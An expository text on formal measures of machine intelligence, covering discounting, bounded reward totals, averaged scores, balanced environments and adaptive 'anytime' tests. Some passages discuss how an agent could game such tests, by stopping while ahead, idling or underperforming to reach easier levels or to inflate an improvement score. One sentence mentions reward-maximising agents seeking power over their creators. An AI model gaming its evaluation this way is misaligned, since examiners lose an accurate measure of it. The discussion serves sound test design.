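If rewards can be negative, their total may stay bounded without converging. If the rewards are −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. Geometric discounting would give this sequence a total of $-\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, or about −0.49 at $\gamma = 0.95$. The 2023 paper instead excludes such environments by requiring every agent's expected total to exist and to lie between −1 and 1.

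#### Utility without separate rewards

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a textbook on the theory behind AIXI and practical approximations to it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops the book's suggestion for including histories that end. It also replaces the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function, which can assign a number to a whole history. One motivation is safety. An agent that only maximises reward might seek power at its creators' expense, so designers may want to specify its goals more directly.

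Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. Since only finitely many things can happen in each cycle, continuity implies that for any $\varepsilon$ there is some cycle after which nothing can change the utility by more than $\varepsilon$. A discounted sum with summable weights is continuous if rewards are bounded. Legg and Hutter's undiscounted total is not, because an environment can delay a reward of 1 for arbitrarily long. So a designer who uses a continuous utility function doesn't need discount weights, but the agent will still largely ignore the distant future.

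#### When the probabilities don't add up to 1

A general utility function also raises the question of what happens when a history ends. AIXI considers every program that could describe its environment, and some of these programs stop producing output. No algorithm can identify and remove them all. The probabilities of the possible next observations may therefore add up to less than 1, and we have to decide what the missing probability means.

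One reading is that the agent dies. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history before it pays. The reward of cycle $t$ has the weight $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 has the value 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of receiving the reward of cycle $t$, so its value is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t} = \frac23.$$

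The missing probability acts like a second discount factor, but one that depends on what the agent does.

Under this reading, the zero point of the reward scale matters, because a dead agent gets 0. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, always choosing action 1 is worth 0 and always choosing action 2 is worth 1/3, so the riskier policy becomes the better one. For an agent that never dies, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change which policy is better. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work showing that agents whose rewards are all negative can become suicidal.

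The other reading is that the program has merely stopped making predictions and the agent doesn't know what comes next. For this case, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way to calculate expected values when some probability is missing, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives no reward, so the result is the same as for death. But if every continuation gives a reward of at least 1 per cycle, always choosing action 2 has a value of 4/3, and the agent should prefer it to action 1.

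Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death. They also find that the second reading makes the agent's expected utility slightly easier to compute. However, their most general utilities under the death reading can't be written as Choquet integrals of this kind.

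## Why did Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace bounded totals with averages?

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in every environment to 1, which keeps their score finite without a discount factor. But nobody can run their formula as a test, because it covers infinitely many environments and infinitely many cycles. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to design a test that an examiner could stop at any time and that would suit people, animals and machines, but they found that the limit on total reward made this harder.

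### A game with three buttons

In their example, a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and a robot presses one of three buttons. If the button matches the ball's cell, the robot receives a reward of $1/2^{k-1}$ in cycle $k$, and otherwise nothing. Each cycle starts with the reward for the previous press, so cycle 1 has no reward and the reward for the first press comes in cycle 2.

A robot that always presses the matching button earns $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots = 1$. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time, so it expects

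$$\frac13\sum_{k=2}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^{k-1}} = \frac13.$$

The first press decides half of the available total, and the first ten decide 99.9%. Suppose a learner presses at random ten times, then works out the rule and never makes another mistake. Its expected total is $\frac13+\frac23\cdot\frac{1}{1{,}024}\approx 0.334$, while a robot that never learns gets 0.333.

Luck matters much more than learning here. The robot that always presses the first button gets its first press right one time in three, in which case it ends up with at least 1/2. A robot that misses the first press but gets every later one right ends up with exactly 1/2.

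### What a bounded total does to a test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mainly object that a bounded total makes agents "very hasty", because they have to collect rewards before these run out. In a complex environment, an intelligent agent may need a long time to find the pattern. By then most of the reward is gone, and the agent scores little better than one that acts at random. Some environments give their rewards later, but they generally need longer descriptions, so they have less weight in Legg and Hutter's formula.

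They also object that the score depends on how long the test lasts. If rewards are never negative, even a random agent's total rises with time. In the three-button game, its expected total is 1/6 after one press and almost 1/3 after ten, although the agent hasn't improved.

The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of cycles. But if the total can't exceed 1, the average after $n$ cycles is at most $1/n$, which tends to zero for every agent. After 1,000 presses, the perfect robot averages 0.001 and the random one about 0.0003.

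This last point means only that an examiner who wants to use averages has to give up the limit on total reward. It isn't a fault in Legg and Hutter's score, which doesn't divide by anything.

### Discounting inside the environment

Hernández-Orallo (2010), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, argues that limiting total reward doesn't get rid of discounting either. Anyone can make an environment reward-bounded by dividing its $i$th reward by $2^i$. The discount function is then "hardwired in the environment", where the agent's designer and the examiner no longer see it. In his view, averaging over all computable environments still amounts to leaving the rewards alone and drawing a discount function at random, with simpler functions more likely. The combined weights $W_k$ that we derived for Legg and Hutter's formula support this view, since they are an ordinary discount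 schedule.

He also considers weights that decline more slowly, but says the first actions, whether "dozens or millions" of them, would still get most of the total. The table shows how much the learner that needs ten presses would gain from such weights. In each row, a perfect player's payments add up to 1, and $j$ is the press number.

| Payment for press $j$ | Share of first press | Share of first ten | Learner's score |
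|---|---|---|---|
| $1/2^j$ | 50% | 99.9% | 0.334 |
| $1/(j(j+1))$ | 50% | 91% | 0.394 |
| proportional to $1/((j+1)\ln^2(j+1))$ | 49% | 81% | 0.463 |
| $1{,}000/((j+999)(j+1{,}000))$ | 0.1% | 1% | 0.993 |
| 1/1,000 for 1,000 presses, then 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.993 |

A long tail alone helps little. The near-harmonic weights in the third row have a far longer tail than those in the second, but almost half of the total still depends on the first press. The learner needs early weights that are nearly equal. With the weights $1{,}000/((j+999)(j+1{,}000))$, which go on forever and sum to 1, the learner loses less than 1% by starting out ignorant.

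So a bounded total can be fair to learners if we know roughly how long they need, but no single schedule can be fair to all of them. Under those same weights, an agent that needs a million presses to learn would have only 0.1% of the total left to earn. An average over 1,000 presses would be no fairer to that agent, but the examiner could run the test for longer without changing any rewards.

### The four parts of the alternative

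Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first restrict the test to reward-sensitive environments. In these, whatever the agent has done so far, it has two possible ways to continue that lead to different total rewards within the next $n$ actions. This excludes an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterwards, as well as Leike and Hutter's environment in which the first action leads to heaven or hell.

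An agent can still make a permanent mistake, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, as long as its actions behind that door still affect its rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prefer this to requiring that the agent can always return, because in many real environments an agent doesn't get a second chance. Some familiar games don't meet the condition that actions must keep affecting rewards. In checkers, for example, a player can reach a position where every move loses. They suggest changing the scoring, for example by making a loss in 45 moves better than a loss in 25.

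The three-button game is already reward-sensitive, because a right press always earns more than a wrong one. But by the twentieth press the difference is less than a millionth. So reward-sensitivity can't keep later actions important unless we also require a minimum difference in reward, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention as an option.

The next change lets rewards range from −1 to 1, with no limit on the total. An agent can then lose what it has earned, so acting fast and carelessly is no longer safe. A negative reward doesn't have to be a punishment. For example, an ape could get nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

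Negative rewards also make it possible to balance an environment, so that an agent acting at random expects a total of 0. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt the three-button game by using a white ball and a black ball. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1, pressing the black ball's button earns −1, and pressing the remaining button earns 0. The white ball is in cell 1 half of the time and in cells 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. The black ball is never in cell 1 and is equally often in the other two. The average rewards are:

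- always pressing button 1: $\frac12 - 0 = 0.5$
- always pressing button 2, or always button 3: $\frac14-\frac12 = -0.25$
- pressing at random: $\frac13(0.5-0.25-0.25) = 0$
- always pressing the white ball's button: 1

The final step is to score the agent by its average reward over a finite number of interactions. A learner that presses at random ten times and then always finds the white ball has an expected average reward of 0.9 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 1,000. A random agent's expected average is 0 however long the test lasts, so any lasting difference from 0 reflects what the agent does.

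To get a single score, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe average over a finite sample of such environments. They replace Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, with the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time. This also excludes environments that would take hours to respond.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) reaches a similar zero point without balancing each environment. It allows negative rewards in Legg and Hutter's formula and uses a reference machine with certain symmetries. Agents that ignore their rewards then score 0 overall, and agents that mostly receive punishment score below 0.

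### A random agent that stops while it is ahead

Examiners usually stop a test after a certain time, not after a certain number of actions, because they don't know how fast the agent is. Hernández-Orallo illustrates the difficulty with students who solve exercises for half an hour:

| Student | Exercises done | Right answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 0.43 |
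| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.01 |

The student who did 5,000 exercises answered at random but has the highest total. Dividing by the time doesn't change the ranking, because all four students had the same half hour. If a score rewards speed at all, a fast enough guesser can beat a slow and competent student. The average per exercise avoids this and puts the guesser last.

But an agent that can choose when to act can also choose to stop. Suppose each random action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent stops as soon as its total is positive. With probability 1/2 it stops after one action with an average of 1. With probability 1/8 it stops after three actions with an average of 1/3, and with probability 1/16 after five with an average of 1/5. Its expected average is

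$$\frac12\cdot 1+\frac18\cdot\frac13+\frac1{16}\cdot\frac15+\dots = \frac{\pi}{2}-1\approx 0.571.$$

The environment is balanced, and the agent has learned nothing. The agent doesn't need to know when the test will end. It is certain to get ahead at some point, although this can take a very long time, so it should act as fast as possible until then.

Hernández-Orallo gives a value of 0.58, which comes from a slightly better stopping rule. The problem is the same as the Chow–Robbins game, in which a player tosses a coin, stops at will and receives the proportion of heads so far. Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, find that the best rule yields about 0.793 on average, which is $2\times0.793-1\approx0.586$ on a scale from −1 to 1. Under this rule, the player sometimes continues even when heads are ahead, for example with two heads and one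 tail, but stops with five heads and three tails.

If rewards are never negative, an agent scored by a bounded total can't gain by stopping, because it can only miss out on rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's switch to averages solved the problem of the hasty agent but made it possible for an agent to do best by doing nothing.

### Counting fewer cycles as idle time passes

Their repair is to ignore more and more of the agent's record while it sits idle. Suppose the agent has completed $n$ actions, the last of them at time $t$, and the examiner stops the test at time $\tau$. The score is then the average of only the first $n^*$ rewards, where

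$$n^* = \left\lfloor n\cdot\frac{t}{\tau}\right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. If an agent performs one action per second for ten seconds and then stops, the formula counts five of its ten rewards after 20 seconds, two after 50 seconds, and none once 100 seconds have passed. When no rewards count, the score is 0. A random agent that stops after a single lucky action loses its reward immediately, because $t/\tau$ is then below 1 and $n^*$ is 0.

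The formula drops the latest rewards first, which hurts an agent that starts badly, recovers and then stops. If its rewards are −1, 1 and 1 in the first three seconds, its average is 1/3. If it then stays idle for three seconds, only the −1 counts.

Hernández-Orallo proves that, in a balanced environment, no random agent that eventually stops can keep a positive score as the test time goes to infinity. If a random agent acts at a constant rate, its score tends to 0 whether it stops or not.

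These theorems concern the limit, but a real test ends after a finite time. An agent that earns 1 in each of its first ten seconds and then stops still has a perfect score 90 seconds later. The theorems also don't prevent an agent from gaining by slowing down, which helps whenever its current score is higher than the score it can expect after its next action. Hernández-Orallo proves that no timing rule is best in every balanced environment. He concludes that a test can reduce these timing effects but not remove them, and he accepts good timing as part of what the test measures.

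He also compares several scoring methods on twelve features he wants in a test, such as giving random agents 0 and treating early and late interactions alike. The repaired average in balanced environments has eleven of them and lacks only robustness to timing. A bounded total lacks most of them but is robust to both stopping and timing.

One possible concern is agents that need longer and longer to think as a problem gets harder. If each action comes at exactly twice the time of the one before, $t/\tau$ never falls below 1/2 before the next action, so about half of the record always counts. Hernández-Orallo writes that $n^*$ will typically fall to zero between actions if each comes at more than twice the time of the one before, but this overstates the formula's effect.

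### A test that adjusts its difficulty and time

An examiner who knows nothing about the agent can't choose suitable environments in advance. A bright and slow agent needs a few complex ones with plenty of time, while a simple and fast agent needs many easy ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "anytime" test therefore starts at the bottom, with a complexity level of 1 and one microsecond per environment, and adjusts as it goes:

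1. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment near the current complexity level that the agent hasn't seen before.
2. Let the agent act until the time is up, and record its average reward $R$.
3. Multiply the complexity level by $1+R/2$ and the time by 1.5, then start again.

The final score is the average of all the recorded rewards. An agent with a perfect reward of 1 moves to environments 1.5 times as complex, and an agent with a reward of −1 moves to environments half as complex.

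The drop is proportional to the reward to discourage cheating. If any negative reward lowered the level by a full step, an agent could score 1 in an easy environment, then −0.01 in the next to return to the easier level, and average almost 0.5 without facing a difficult one. Under the actual rule, it would need a reward of −2/3 to undo the rise, which brings its average down to 1/6.

Steadily increasing the time per environment lets the test find the agent's speed, but it lowers the scores of slow agents. The time per environment exceeds one second only after 35 environments, so an agent that needs a second per action scores 0 in all 35, although together they last less than three seconds. After 20 minutes, the test has completed 49 environments, so even perfect play in the other 14 gives a score of only $14/49\approx0.29$. The test would have to run for about seven weeks before the agent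 could play in half of the environments.

So a short early period again decides most of the score, this time because every environment counts equally, however briefly it runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that slow agents will collect many zeros, and say that the examiner can start with a longer time if the agent's speed is roughly known. They also define a version that counts interactions instead of seconds. An agent that scores badly on the timed version but well on this one is probably intelligent but slow.

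### Twenty people against a simple learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to a program and to 20 students and staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much discounted reward to expect from each action in each situation.

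Each environment was a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through it in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards. The environments were balanced because the two behaved alike except for the sign of their rewards. The people saw neutral symbols and had to find out which one to follow. Each person completed seven exercises, each with 3 to 9 cells and 20 to 80 steps, for a total of 350 steps.

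The program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse when the pattern was more complex, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.44 for the program and −0.26 for the people.

With 20 people, the trial could easily have missed a small difference, but a test of general intelligence should show a large one between a person and a table of numbers. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They had tuned the program's settings to this kind of environment, and the program started afresh in each exercise, while people could use what they remembered from earlier ones. More fundamentally, they suspected the choice of environments. Sampling that favours simple programs produces mostly simple patterns, with little chance to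 build on earlier knowledge or deal with other intelligent agents.

During tuning, the researchers tried 400 combinations of learning rate and discount factor and chose $\gamma = 0.35$, which gives the next reward 65% of the total weight. Although the test weighted every step of an exercise equally, a very short-sighted program did best, presumably because staying close to Good brings reward right away. This fits Hernández-Orallo's view that discounting can be useful for designing an agent even if it is a poor way to grade one.

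#### A longer trial without people

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) compared Q-learning with three simpler agents over 10,000 steps per environment. One moved at random. A "trivial follower" moved to Good's cell if it was adjacent and otherwise moved at random. An "oracle" knew where Good would go next.

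In an example with eight cells, the random agent's average settled at 0, the follower's near 0.5, Q-learning's at about 0.625 and the oracle's at about 0.83. The oracle fell short of the maximum partly because it looked only one step ahead, which is sometimes a bad policy. In 100 environments with three cells and 100 with nine, Q-learning again overtook the follower, but slowly, especially with nine cells. Q-learning performed worse in more complex environments, while complexity hardly affected the other three agents.

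Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took this as evidence that a test derived from theory can work in practice. The order of the four agents is sensible, but because Q-learning learns slowly, the results depend heavily on the length of the test. An average over 10,000 steps mostly measures what Q-learning has learned, whereas the exercises with people ended after at most 80 steps. Neither trial used the version of the test with rising difficulty and time, so neither tested the fix for agents that stop early.

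*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned Legg and Hutter's formula into a test more directly, by running randomly chosen programs as environments. It borrowed some ideas from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe. Agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher, though the researchers tried only one reference machine.

### Letting the agent decide when to be graded

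Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose a different way to give agents time to learn. They assume that every environment is a game that ends after finitely many moves, because they see no clear standard of good behaviour for an endless task. The agent has a fixed amount of time and starts in a learning phase, where rewards don't count. It decides when to switch to the evaluation phase and can't switch back. Its score is its average reward over the games it completes after switching.

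The game restarts at the switch, because otherwise an agent could wait until it was about to win, switch, collect the reward and stop. Schaul and colleagues also considered scoring how much an agent improves, but an agent could then raise its score by playing badly on purpose at first. Like Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, they use an average because a total would favour "hyperactive" agents that act very fast and at random.

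In the three-button game, a learner could practise for ten presses, switch to scored play, and then earn a perfect score. Early mistakes would then not affect the score at all, whereas a long average only dilutes them. But the score would also not reflect how fast the agent learned. An agent that needs ten practice games gets the same score as one that needs ten thousand, if both finish practising in time. Legg and Hutter, who consider learning speed central to intelligence, would presumably object.

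The stopping problem can return in the evaluation phase. If the game waits for the agent's next move, an agent could win one game by luck and then do nothing. Schaul and colleagues prefer games that continue without waiting and count a missing move as a "pass". An idle agent would then keep completing games and usually lose them. They sketched this test but didn't run it.

### Counting tasks by the difficulty of their solutions

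*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) moves from how to weight cycles to how to weight tasks. The C-test was an earlier test in which people continued sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j. The difficulty of a sequence depended on the shortest program that produces it, which describes both the task and its solution. For an environment, the two need different descriptions, because a very complicated environment may have a very simple solution.

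Hernández-Orallo therefore defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that performs acceptably, for example one that scores at least 0.9 out of 1. A task in which every action leads to a good result has the lowest possible difficulty, and a task in which no policy performs acceptably has infinite difficulty. The score adds up the agent's success rates at all levels of difficulty.

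This sum is finite even if every level counts equally, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula needs shrinking weights to stay finite. A policy that is 80 bits long can't succeed at a task with a difficulty above 80, because any task it succeeds at has a difficulty of at most 80 by definition, so higher levels add nothing to the sum. The choice of reference machine still matters, because there can be infinitely many tasks at the same level, and Hernández-Orallo gives simpler ones more weight.

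For the rewards within a task, he requires only that the expected result lie between 0 and 1. A footnote mentions a discounted sum, with $\gamma$ close to 1, as one common option. An examiner who uses this sum has to choose a discount factor again.
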